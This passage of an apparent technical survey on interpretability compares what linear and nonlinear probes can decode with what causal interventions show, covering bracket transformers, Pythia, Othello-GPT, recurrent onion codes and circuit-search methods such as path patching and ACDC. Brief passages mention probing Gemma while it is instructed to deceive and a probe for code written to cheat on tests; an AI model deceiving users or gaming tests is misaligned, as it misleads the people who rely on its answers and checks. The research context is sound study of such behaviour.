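The variables seem to appear in the order in which the algorithm would compute them. But probes could also recover the intermediate variables from untrained copies of the networks, in some cases almost as well. The high score for the quotients was mostly present before training, which closed at most about a third of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Training closed 98% of that gap for B^D and 89% for the answer.

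To find out what the output positions use, Darade and Thorat first blocked their attention to the position of D. Blocking it in layer 0 alone had no effect, but blocking it in layers 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 73%. Blocking it in all ten layers reduced accuracy to 32%, roughly what a network could achieve by guessing D, because most of these bases allow only three or four possible questions about a number. Blocking layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%, but also blocking layer 1 reduced it to 35%. The output positions therefore depend mainly on what they read in early layers. This result alone doesn't rule out that they read the quotient, since probes could already recover it in those layers.

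An attention head computes a query at the position that receives information, and a key and a value at each position it can read. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the head passes on the weighted values. In the decisive experiment, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the position of D with those from a run on a donor prompt. They did this at every layer, and the rest of the run used the original prompt.

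Suppose the original prompt asks for digit 1 of 300 in base 16, so the correct answer is 2. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for three donors, next to the average result over the test prompts.

| Donor | Its rounded quotient | Answer if the output reads the quotient | Answer if the output reads only D | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 500 | 31 | 31 mod 16 = 15 | 2 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
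| B = 10 | 30 | 30 mod 16 = 14 | 2 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| D = 0 | 300 | 300 mod 16 = 12 | 12 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

Both hypotheses predict the same results for donors with a different D, so those donors show only that the patch works. Donors with a different N or B distinguish the hypotheses, and their results show that the output positions read D rather than the quotient.

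This experiment avoids several weaknesses of ablating a probe's direction. It replaces everything the output positions read from the position of D, so the researchers did not have to guess the right direction. The quotient also could not leave that position by another route, since only the output positions come after it. The readable quotient is therefore not an intermediate variable that the network computes at D and sends to the output. Darade and Thorat suggest that it might appear there anyway because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that help form the answer at the output may produce related quantities elsewhere.

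### The sparse circuit and what remains unexplained

The quotient might still form at another position and reach the output from there. Darade and Thorat looked for such a route with a greedy search that started at the output positions and worked backwards. For each connection between two positions, they blocked attention in a growing number of layers. They kept the connection if blocking it lowered accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, then searched in the same way for connections into the position it came from.

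The resulting circuits kept 20% of the layer-edges (connections between two positions at one layer). Accuracy was still 93.4% when the other connections into the circuit's positions were blocked. The three networks' circuits shared 17 of the 18 connections between positions that appeared in any of them. In the shared circuit, the digits of N, the digits of B and the value of D each reach the output positions by a separate path.

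None of the kept connections carries N or B to the position of D, so the quotient cannot form there in the pruned network. The network still answers most questions correctly, which confirms the patching result by a different method. Some other contribution may account for the missing 6.4 percentage points, and the search does not prove that the circuit is the smallest or the only one that would work.

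The search covered attention connections and left the MLPs intact. The results show how N, B and D reach the output positions, but not how those positions combine them. The network could still compute B^D, divide, round down and take the remainder, all at the output. Darade and Thorat acknowledge this limit and describe their claim as narrower than saying the network never uses the formula.

An interchange intervention at the output positions could test the remaining possibility. Suppose a researcher copies the part thought to hold the rounded quotient from a run with N = 500, B = 16 and D = 1, where the quotient is 31, into a run with N = 300, B = 10 and D = 1, where the answer is normally 0. If the copied part holds the quotient and the network then takes the remainder in base 10, the answer should become 1. If it holds the finished answer from the first run, the answer should become 15.

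### Bracket transformers

The verdict is less clear for the models in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. These two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, predict the next symbol in sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model must know the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, called the top of the stack. The researchers also probed for depth, the number of unclosed brackets, and distance, how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting.

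They measured accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners. The base models had 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, and harder versions had up to 40 types and a depth of up to 18. In the harder versions, probes for depth reached an R² between 0.71 and 0.89. Distance was much less readable, and in the base model its predicted and true values had a correlation of only 0.35.

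Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions. Blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to the top of the stack reduced accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random edge reduced it by 0.014. The remaining accuracy, about 3%, is close to what guessing the bracket type would give.

The random edge is a weak control, however. The edge to the top of the stack carries about 98% of the attention weight, so blocking a random edge usually changes the head's output very little, and no other edge is strong enough for a fair comparison. Activation patching provides better evidence. Restoring the clean activation at the closing bracket before the second layer's attention repaired none of the errors, and restoring it afterwards repaired all of them. The architecture guarantees full recovery afterwards, but the lack of any recovery before this attention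 step shows that the step retrieves the bracket type.

The distance results show how hard it is to choose a fair control for an ablation. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in a model with 64-dimensional activations.

| Directions removed | Drop with the probe's directions | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
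| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing random directions did more damage than removing the same number of the probe's directions, at every number tested. But the two removals may not change the activation by the same amount. Eight random directions out of 64 contain, on average, an eighth of an activation's squared length, while the probe's directions may contain much less. Removing two to eight of the probe's directions may therefore have a small effect partly because it changes the activation less.

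What the ablation shows also depends on where it was done. The probes read the output of the second layer, which is the last. If the researchers also ablated directions there, the attention step had already happened, and only the final output matrix could still use depth or distance. As with Huang and Chang's final-layer object tokens, the result would then show that the last stage does not depend on the variable, but not whether an earlier stage did.

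Another experiment suggests that an earlier stage did use these directions. The researchers mapped the probe's directions into the query and key spaces of the second layer's attention, removed those components and recalculated the attention weights. Removing 8 dimensions reduced attention to the top of the stack by 0.78, and removing 32 reduced it by 0.89. Removing the components from only the queries or only the keys also had a strong effect. The directions that seemed inert in the residual stream therefore affect where the model attends. The paper compares this effect with that of the residual-stream ablation, but a comparison with random directions in the query and key spaces would better test whether the probe's directions are special, because removing random directions also did great damage in the residual stream.

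Another result in the same paper shows directly that an ablation can miss a variable the model uses. A probe on the final residual stream identified the type of the top bracket with 100% accuracy, but ablating the probe's direction had a much smaller effect than blocking the attention edge. The authors infer that the model uses this information in the attention pattern, not in the residual stream. But the output matrix receives only the residual stream, so whenever the model answers correctly, the bracket type must be there in a form the matrix can use, which means the ablation must have left enough of it intact.

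Blocking a single edge can also produce a misleading null result. The researchers trained four models of the same design to match a verb to its subject in template sentences. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance, about 50%. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, and accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers blocked attention in both layers.

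### A truth probe whose direction is not inert

Ablating only part of a probe's direction can make that direction look less causal than it is. In the truthfulness experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, ablating features that ranked high for both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of answers, against 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. They ranked features for the probe by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights. This ranking does not account for how strongly each feature is active.

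A feature contributes f(w·d) to the probe's score, where f is its activation, d is its direction and w is the probe's weight vector. In an invented example, a feature with w·d = 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with w·d = 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. Ranking by alignment puts the first feature higher, although the second adds far more to the score. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also selected features in a way that took activations into account. The table compares sets of 16 features.

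| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest estimated effect on the model's output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects behaviour. Removing the first set in the table flipped almost as many, although the researchers chose that set using only the probe and the activations, not measured effects on the output. The experiment therefore shows that alignment is a poor way to select features, but not that the probe is largely unrelated to what the model uses.

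In a test on 800 statements, Gemma was instructed to deceive. Removing the features that ranked high for both the probe and the model changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features push the model towards answering True, and removing them does not make it more honest.

A sparse autoencoder can also fail to capture what a probe reads. When Tiwari and colleagues applied the method to a probe for code written to cheat on tests, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating the selected features barely changed the probe's predictions on the original activations. If such an ablation also left behaviour unchanged, that would be weak evidence about whether the model uses the probed variable, since most of the variable's signal would remain.

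### Steering during the training of Pythia

Xun tested a narrow kind of intervention, adding a vector of length one along the probe's direction, and found a null result in 43 of 48 combinations of Pythia model and checkpoint. Xun counted an effect as null if it was less than two standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors of the same length. About two of 48 effects would exceed that threshold by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of real effects. In four of them, all within the first 2,000 training steps, pushing towards the right answer made it slightly less likely.

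The same vector was a much larger intervention at some checkpoints than at others, relative to the model's typical activations. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activation's coordinate along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at the first checkpoint to 2.16 at the last. The vector was therefore about 26 times the typical value at the first checkpoint and less than half of it at the last. Xun also tried other strengths and found no clear increase in effect, so it is less likely that the intervention was simply too weak.

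Pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect, but the models may still have used the variable. By the last checkpoint, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's own answers separated correct from incorrect options with an AUROC of 0.968, so it must have used the relevant information in some form. A search with DAS could test whether the model uses another direction at the same site.

Probe scores at the first checkpoint may be high only because the variable was easy to read from the wording of the prompt. Probing untrained models and the text alone would show how much of the readability came from training. Without those baselines, "readable before causal" may describe a variable that was readable from the start and a direction that the models never used.

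### Causal direction that is missing from yes/no answers

A language model might represent the right answer but fail to give it in the format the question requires. Ding and Zhang (2026) argue in *Causal Tongue-Tie* that this happens with questions about cause and effect. They used 80 items in which a short story contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, linear probes recovered the causal direction described in the story with at least 96.9% accuracy, but the models' yes/no answers were right only 35 to 53% of the time.

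Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8% of the time when Ding and Zhang asked it to choose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one in the opposite direction, but only 26.3% of the time when they asked a plain yes/no question. We would expect this gap if the output stage fails to use information that the model has.

In the analysis of answer probabilities, the correct arrow was always option A, so a preference for the first option could also produce a high score. That preference is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the same model chose A less than 40% of the time in another test where A was always correct. In that test, option A was "Yes, c causes e" and option B was "No, c does not cause e".

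Ding and Zhang's interventions provide weaker evidence than the change of format. They found a direction that separates a question from its reversed version and removed it in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. On commonsense items, this reduced the difference between the model's next-word probabilities for the two versions by 96%, while removing a random direction left it almost unchanged. But the average coordinate along the chosen direction was about 26, with a standard deviation of less than 4, so setting it to zero moved the activation almost seven standard deviations from the average. The effect may come partly from putting the model in an unnatural state.

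Replacing the coordinate with its average from commonsense items hardly changed the accuracy of the yes/no answers. This was a weak test, because the averages for the two kinds of items differed by only about half a standard deviation. A larger change, setting the coordinate two standard deviations above the commonsense average, also had no clear effect. Neither test swapped the coordinate between a question and its reversed version, which would have tested the causal direction more directly.

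The researchers then took 42 items that the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the whole final-token activation in the last layer with one from a correctly answered commonsense item. The answer became correct in 57% of cases, compared with 31% when the activations came from random items. If they replaced the output of that layer, no attention or MLP remains after it, so the model must give the donor's answer. The success rate would then only measure how often the two items have the same correct answer, and would not show that the causal direction recovered by the probe can correct the model.

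It is also unclear what the probe detects. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their original causal-direction label partly coincides with the format of the question. Probes trained on one phrasing averaged only 67% accuracy on the others. On a more controlled set of items that separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlations, both the probes and Qwen2.5-14B's yes/no answers were correct, so the gap disappeared. The evidence for a failure at the output stage comes mainly from the arrow format, and repeating that test with the options in random order would be a simple check.

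### Using the mismatch to search for a circuit

A variable that can be decoded where the model does not use it mainly helps researchers eliminate hypotheses. In base-digit extraction, the probe results suggested that the network computes a quotient at the position of D. Patching ruled this out, so the search moved to the output positions. But researchers found the circuit by blocking attention connections and measuring the loss of accuracy, and that search would have been the same without probes.

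The bracket circuit was also found through causal tests. Attention weights suggested which edge to block, and blocking and patching confirmed its role. The inert depth directions did not identify that edge. In the month calculation, the circular arrangement of months suggested that the model might move around that circle to get its answer, but a causal search led Feucht and colleagues to ordinary base-10 addition at the final token.

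The truth-probe, Pythia and causal-direction studies did not isolate a circuit. Their results leave open which components use the information, and the Pythia and causal-direction results also leave open whether the probe found the right variable or direction. When a probe and an intervention disagree like this, the most useful next step is usually to patch what later components receive from the site. A null result from that patching rules out more than a null result from ablating the probe's direction, and a positive result identifies the next connection to trace.

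## When a state matters but no probe reads the variable from it

A state that is causal but not decodable suggests a hidden circuit more directly than the opposite mismatch does, because some computation seems to remain between that state and the output. Huang and Chang's middle-layer object tokens are an example. But there are at least six possible explanations for this mismatch, and several don't require a hidden circuit.

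| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not yet computed the variable | Probe for the variable in later layers, and for its likely ingredients in this one | The ingredients are readable here, and the variable only later |
| The probe has the wrong target | Probe for closely related variables | A linear probe recovers one of them, and changing that variable moves the output as predicted |
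| The code is nonlinear | Train a nonlinear probe and a control task | The nonlinear probe clearly beats its control, and no linear probe does |
| The information is spread over several positions | Probe and patch the positions together | The probe works only on the combined positions |
| The state holds an instruction, not an answer | Copy the state into a run on a different input | The model performs the same operation on the new input |
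| The intervention is an artefact | Try random changes of the same size, and hold later neurons within their natural range | Random changes work too, or the effect disappears |

### Steering without decodability

A function vector is a direction that makes a language model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when the prompt contains no examples of it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted function vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task and each of eight prompt wordings, Nadaf recorded the activation at the last token for 15 inputs with five worked examples in the prompt, and again for the same inputs without examples. The function vector is the difference between the two averages:

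v = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples)

Nadaf then added αv to the last token's activation in prompts without examples, tried strengths α from 0.5 to 5 at different layers, and kept the best accuracy.

To test decodability, Nadaf used the model's own output layer as a logit lens. The lens succeeded on a prompt if the first token of the right answer ranked in its top ten. A task counted as steerable or decodable in a model if the corresponding accuracy passed 10%.

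| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The lens finds the answer** | 58 | 3 |
| **The lens does not find the answer** | 10 | 1 |

The most striking of the ten cases is naming capitals in Llama-3.1-8B. With the best wording, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the lens found it for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer.

The split of 10 against 3 depends on how we score steering. Nadaf defines success by the average accuracy over the eight wordings, but the reported counts match scoring by the best wording instead. If we apply the stated definition to the published averages, 9 cases are steerable but not decodable and 8 are decodable but not steerable, so neither mismatch is clearly more common.

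The lens is also a weak measure of decodability because, unlike a trained linear probe, it misses anything outside the directions the output layer uses. Nadaf tried to correct for this by learning a scaling and an offset for each coordinate at each layer. That check started from 14 steerable but undecodable cases instead of 10, and the correction made only one of them decodable. But rescaling coordinates cannot rotate the activation, so the corrected lens is still much weaker than a trained linear probe.

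Another problem is that the two measurements come from different runs. Nadaf applied the lens to unsteered prompts, on which Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own ranking of possible next tokens, so it will rarely find an answer the model is not about to give.

When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs of the same task, its best score was still only 7.8%. If the lens covered the last layer, this is hard to reconcile with steering's 88% accuracy. The two probably differ because steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five output tokens, while the lens checked only the next token.

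### What the nonlinear probe added

Nadaf next trained a probe with 1,024 hidden units on the unsteered activations and tested it on held-out inputs. Nadaf also trained a control probe on randomly reassigned answers, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. Nadaf counted a case as decodable if the real probe's top-ten accuracy was at least 10% and at least 5 percentage points above the control probe's.

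| Model and task | Steering, best wording (%) | Logit lens (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) | Control (%) | Decodable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, capital | 88 | 5.6 | 39.6 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Llama, category of a noun | 40 | 2.3 | 44.1 | 18.4 | Yes |
| Llama Instruct, first letter | 96 | 4.7 | 49.3 | 30.9 | Yes |
| Gemma Instruct, first letter | 100 | 8.1 | 91.2 | 34.6 | Yes |
| Mistral Instruct, capital | 54 | 5.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | Yes |
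| Llama, first letter | 46 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 30.9 | No |
| Llama, colour of an object | 48 | 2.4 | 82.4 | 88.2 | No |
| Gemma Instruct, colour of an object | 90 | 5.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | No |
| Mistral Instruct, colour of an object | 88 | 7.1 | 88.2 | 98.5 | No |
| Mistral Instruct, synonym | 44 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 | No |

The five cases where the probe closed the gap suggest that the state contained information about the answer in a form the output layer could not read. Nadaf describes this information as nonlinearly encoded, but without a trained linear probe for comparison, we cannot tell whether the encoding is nonlinear or is linear along directions the output layer does not read.

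Nadaf treats the five remaining cases as the strongest evidence of steering without decodability, but the probe had little chance of success in most of them. Three involve object colours. There are only about eight colours, so a list of ten guesses can include nearly all of them, and the control scores too high for the real probe to beat. In Gemma-2 Base, the nonlinear probe failed this test even though the logit lens found the right colour 73% of the time, so a failed test is not evidence that the colour is missing.

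The synonym case has a different weakness, which is that few of its items share an answer. The right answer for a test word therefore seldom occurs as a label in training, and the probe learns to give absent labels low scores. The same problem probably explains why the probe scored 0% on past tenses in Mistral Base, where the lens scored 100%. It also makes the probe's success with capitals in Llama, which peaked at layer 2 of 32, harder to interpret. Few countries share a capital, so the probe may have relied on first tokens that several capitals have in common.

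### Instructions and answers

A simpler explanation for why the lens could not find the answers is that the vector did not contain them. Nadaf added the same vector whether the prompt asked about France or Italy, so it cannot contain "Paris" or "Rome". It must carry something closer to "name the capital", and later layers combine that instruction with the country in the prompt.

Other results in the study fit this account. When Nadaf passed the vectors through the output layer, on average at most 3.5% of the 50 top-ranked tokens were correct answers to the task. Vectors from one wording also worked with other wordings. For capitals in Llama, average accuracy was 66.5% with the original wording and 63.2% with a different one. The vectors for this task worked best around layers 6 and 7, whereas the answers that the lens could read usually appeared from layer 22 onwards.

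On this reading, the experiment compares the causal effect of the task with the decodability of a different variable, the answer. Training a linear probe to identify the task across wordings would give a fairer comparison. The probe would probably succeed, because the function vector is a difference between averages, which a linear probe can use.

The model still performs some computation between the instruction and the answer, and a researcher could try to trace it, but the mismatch gives no information about its steps. Steering at several times the natural difference may also work through pathways that the model does not normally use, a possibility Nadaf raises by citing Makelov and colleagues. Repeating the comparison at α = 1, where the added vector equals the natural difference, would reduce that risk.

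### How a better target closed the gap in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games. The model, Othello-GPT, received only the list of moves and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time.

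The Othello network mentioned earlier is an example. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares failed on it, while nonlinear probes succeeded. The linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than their 27% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues also used gradients from the nonlinear probe to edit the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The board state therefore affected the model's predictions even though linear probes could not decode it accurately, and the researchers concluded that the model represents it nonlinearly.

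Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) made linear probes succeed by changing only the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they labeled the discs of the player about to move "mine" and the opponent's discs "yours". The table shows probe accuracy in a late layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 74.4% |
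| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.5% |

The first score is about what a probe would get if it recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc. Roughly half the squares are empty over a whole game, so such a probe would be right about ½ + ½ × ½ = 75% of the time.

A disc's colour is the XOR of whose disc it is and which colour moves next, so the nonlinear probe probably computed the colour from these two linearly readable facts.

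The new labels also passed a causal test. In 1,000 positions, Nanda and colleagues tried to change the colour of one disc, then counted the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal moves it missed. Without intervention, the model averaged 2.72 errors. Editing with the nonlinear probe reduced this to 0.12, and adding the linear probe's direction at every layer reduced it to 0.10. The linear method was also better at removing a disc, with 0.02 errors against 0.11.

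The middle of the network also seems to contain only this one linear code. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained linear probes after layer 5, which reached 99.4% accuracy, then removed their directions and trained new probes. The new probes reached only 33%, which the paper treats as chance. A nonlinear copy could still exist.

Othello-GPT also contains a small example of information spread over positions. Each move has its own token, so before the first attention layer, the state at the latest move has received no information from the earlier ones. A linear probe could tell whether a square was empty with 76.8% accuracy at that point and 98.9% immediately after the first attention step. Attention only had to collect a list of moves, but a researcher who probed only the earlier state might have suspected an elaborate hidden computation.

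Finding a linear target made this step easy to trace, because a linear readout of the residual stream splits into one term for each component that has written to it. Nanda and colleagues could therefore compare the "empty" direction with what each first-layer head writes when a square has been played. The best-matching head wrote in roughly the opposite direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86.

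### Structure shared among the linear probes

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Training them separately does not reveal whether "D3 is mine" and "D3 is yours" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that forces the directions to share parts. It learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each label, and a linear map M that turns the activation h into a matrix. The score for a square s with label c is

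score(s, c) = r_sᵀ M(h) f_c

With 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each label, this probe reached about 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate probes. Interventions based on it brought move errors close to zero. Its contribution is to show that the 192 directions are built from fewer pieces. Multiplying those pieces back together gave directions that closely matched those of separately trained linear probes. The score is still linear in h, so the new probe makes nothing newly readable.

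The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the model was never given. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The figure was 24% for probes trained on random codes for the same board positions, so the probe's design and the statistics of the game account for only part of the pattern.

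It is less clear that the tensor form is better than an ordinary compression of the linear probes. Lee and colleagues compressed the 192 directions to 80 dimensions, which takes about as many parameters as the tensor probe, and accuracy dropped to 85%. But the tensor probe can use up to 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions and was trained directly for accuracy. A linear probe trained from the start with the same limit would be a fairer comparison. The researchers do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products, and they leave the link to its mechanism for later work.

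### A code that stores position as magnitude

Sometimes no change of target will help because the network uses a nonlinear code. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found one in gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. The GRUs had to read up to nine tokens and then repeat them.

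A one-number version of the code shows how it works. Suppose each of three tokens is +1 or −1, and the network stores them with shrinking weights:

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 1.56 |
| + | + | − | 1.24 |
| + | − | + | 0.76 |
| + | − | − | 0.44 |
| − | + | + | −0.44 |
| − | + | − | −0.76 |
| − | − | + | −1.24 |
| − | − | − | −1.56 |

All eight sequences have different values of h, so h identifies the sequence. The sign of h gives the first token, because the other two contribute at most 0.56 in magnitude. To decode 0.76, the network outputs + and subtracts 1, which leaves −0.24. It then outputs − and adds 0.4, which leaves 0.16, so the last token is +. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

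A linear probe on h can use only one threshold. That works for x₁, but x₂ changes sign three times down the table, so the best threshold classifies only six of the eight sequences correctly. For x₃, the best threshold classifies five correctly. The state is still causal for every token. For example, subtracting 0.8 from h changes x₂ from + to − without changing the other two tokens. An ordinary interchange intervention along a direction cannot change x₂ alone, because there is only one direction and swapping the value along it replaces the whole sequence.

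The table compares a small GRU with a large one. The onion probe and onion intervention use learned token vectors and a learned scale for each position.

| Accuracy | 64 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1% | 99% |
| Nonlinear probe | 4% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 100% |
| Linear intervention on single tokens | 0% | 100% |
| Onion intervention | 87% | 94% |

The standard nonlinear probe failed on the small network because it had to predict all the tokens at once, whereas the code has to be peeled one token at a time. A nonlinear probe can therefore fail simply because its design does not suit the code. The large network has room for a separate subspace for each position, but the small network has only 64 dimensions, far too few to keep apart the 270 directions needed for 30 possible tokens at nine positions.

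The small network can use this code only because it receives each output token as its next input, which helps it subtract that token from the state. When the researchers removed this feedback, networks of the same size learned a different code, which a linear probe recovered with 89% accuracy.

In this case a mismatch did lead to a mechanism. The small networks repeated sequences correctly, but linear interventions on single tokens and then on pairs of tokens failed, which ruled out two hypotheses. Csordás and colleagues next looked at the gates that control how much of each input enters the state. In the small network the gates closed gradually from one token to the next, which suggested a third hypothesis, the shrinking weights.

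Regressing the activation on the variables, as Shen and colleagues' encoding probe does, can reveal an onion code more easily than decoding can, because the activation is a linear function of the variables but decoding them takes a nonlinear one. In the one-number example, h is an exact weighted sum of the three tokens, so the regression recovers the weights 1, 0.4 and 0.16 and explains all the variance. The second token accounts for 13% of the variance and the third for 2%.

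An onion code also differs from an unfinished computation, although a nonlinear probe may succeed on both. We can change one token in an onion code without changing the others. The XOR network's initial state does not yet contain the XOR as a separate quantity, so we cannot change the XOR without changing one of the two bits.

### Why transformers may favour linear codes

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers have to store many variables linearly. Attention moves information between positions by multiplying it by matrices, and the output layer is also a matrix. Suppose such a component reads a variable from the state h as the weighted sum w·h. Two contexts with the same value of the variable must then give the same w·h, so their states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The variable therefore occupies the same direction in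 every context, and a linear probe can find it.

The proof assumes much of what it concludes, because it covers only variables that a later component can recover linearly. The experiment is more informative. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same state scored only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. A linear code is therefore necessary when the component that reads it is linear, but optional when that component is nonlinear.

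For an ordinary transformer, the argument is strongest at the final state, because the output layer is itself a linear readout. If a linear probe cannot recover the model's own answer from that state, the problem is almost certainly the probe. The argument is weaker in earlier layers, because an MLP can use combinations that no linear probe could read, such as the XOR of two bits. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not cover variables used in nonlinear steps, such as the matching of queries and keys.

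Linear transport does not rule out an onion code either. If an attention head multiplies an onion state by a matrix W, the result is

W(e₁ + 0.4e₂ + 0.16e₃) = We₁ + 0.4We₂ + 0.16We₃

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the token vectors. The relative weights survive the move, and a later nonlinear component could still peel the layers. Csordás and colleagues suspect that such codes could arise in transformers but did not test any. With the evidence so far, a linear code is the better first guess for a transformer, and Othello-GPT shows that a failed linear probe is not enough reason to abandon it.

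### An order of tests

A researcher who finds a state that is causal but not decodable can try the explanations roughly in order of cost.

1. **Change the target.** This needs only new labels for activations that the researcher has already saved. Useful candidates are the same quantity relative to the current player, position or speaker, the ingredients of the variable, and the task itself. Since many variables are readable by accident, the new target should also pass an intervention, as "mine" and "yours" did.
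2. **Pool positions.** Train one probe on several positions together, and patch them together. A pooled probe can do some of the combining itself, so its success shows that the ingredients are present but not that the model has combined them.
3. **Add probe capacity, with controls.** Report a trained linear probe next to the nonlinear one. The control must leave room for the real probe to win, so there should be many more possible answers than guesses, and the test answers should occur in training. Regressing the activation on the variable can catch codes that are hard to decode.
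4. **Check for artefacts.** Repeat the intervention at its natural strength, compare it with random changes of the same size, and look for pernicious divergence in later layers. If the effect survives only at several times the natural strength, there may be no mismatch to explain.
5. **Propose a hidden computation.** The proposal should name the intermediate variables, the layers where each should become readable, and the output that should follow when a researcher swaps one of them between two runs.

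## Tracing the steps between a flagged state and the output

A mismatch marks a place in a network, but many circuits could produce the same mismatch, as with the two XOR networks in the first section. To tell them apart, a researcher writes down candidate algorithms, chooses which parts of the network to treat as units, searches for the connections that matter, and tests what each connection carries.

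### Writing down candidate algorithms

Candidate algorithms are easiest to tell apart when they use different intermediate variables. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113. Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the network could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. Probes recovered a² and −b² after the attention step, but not a + b or a − b. Boundless DAS also supported the square-and-subtract algorithm.

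An interchange intervention should give different results under the two candidates. Suppose the network is given a = 5 and b = 2, so the answer is 21, and a researcher copies in one part of its state from a donor run with a = 7 and b = 1. If that part holds a², the answer should become 49 − 4 = 45. If it holds a + b, the answer should become 8 × 3 = 24. Testing a link in a circuit requires a prediction this specific about the value that passes along it.

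### Path patching

Path patching tests one connection, from a sending component to a receiving one. The researcher runs the model on a clean and a corrupted input and saves every component's output. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can work out what the receiver would get if only the sender's direct contribution changed:

r′ = r_clean − s_clean + s_corrupted

Here r is the receiver's input and s is the sender's output. The researcher gives r′ to the receiver alone, runs the rest of the model normally, and measures the change in the answer. Researchers usually start at the output, find the components that affect it directly, and then look for the senders that affect those components.

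Each connection needs its own run, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, even without distinguishing token positions. Every layer has 12 attention heads and one MLP. A head with l earlier layers can receive input from 13l components and the initial token encoding, separately for its queries, keys and values. The total also includes connections into the MLPs and the final output.

A mismatch can reduce the number of connections to trace. If the flagged state comes after the sixth of the 12 layers and we treat everything computed up to that point as a single source, 7,588 remain.

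### Greedy edge removal

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the search:

1. Start with the whole network and a threshold τ.
2. Take the components in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each connection into a component, replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted run.
4. Measure how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model. If the increase is below τ, remove the connection permanently.
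5. Continue until no connections are left to test.

The greedy search for the base-digit circuit worked similarly on connections between positions. For GPT-2 small, ACDC could need up to 32,491 tests, though it can skip the inputs of any component that no longer has a route to the output.

The circuit that the search finds depends on the threshold and the order in which connections are tested. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two signals, and both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Removing the first connection changes nothing, so the search discards it. Removing the second then changes the output from 1 to 0, so the search keeps it. If the order were reversed, the search would keep the first connection instead. Either circuit reproduces the full model's output on these inputs but omits its backup connection.

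### Estimating every connection from gradients

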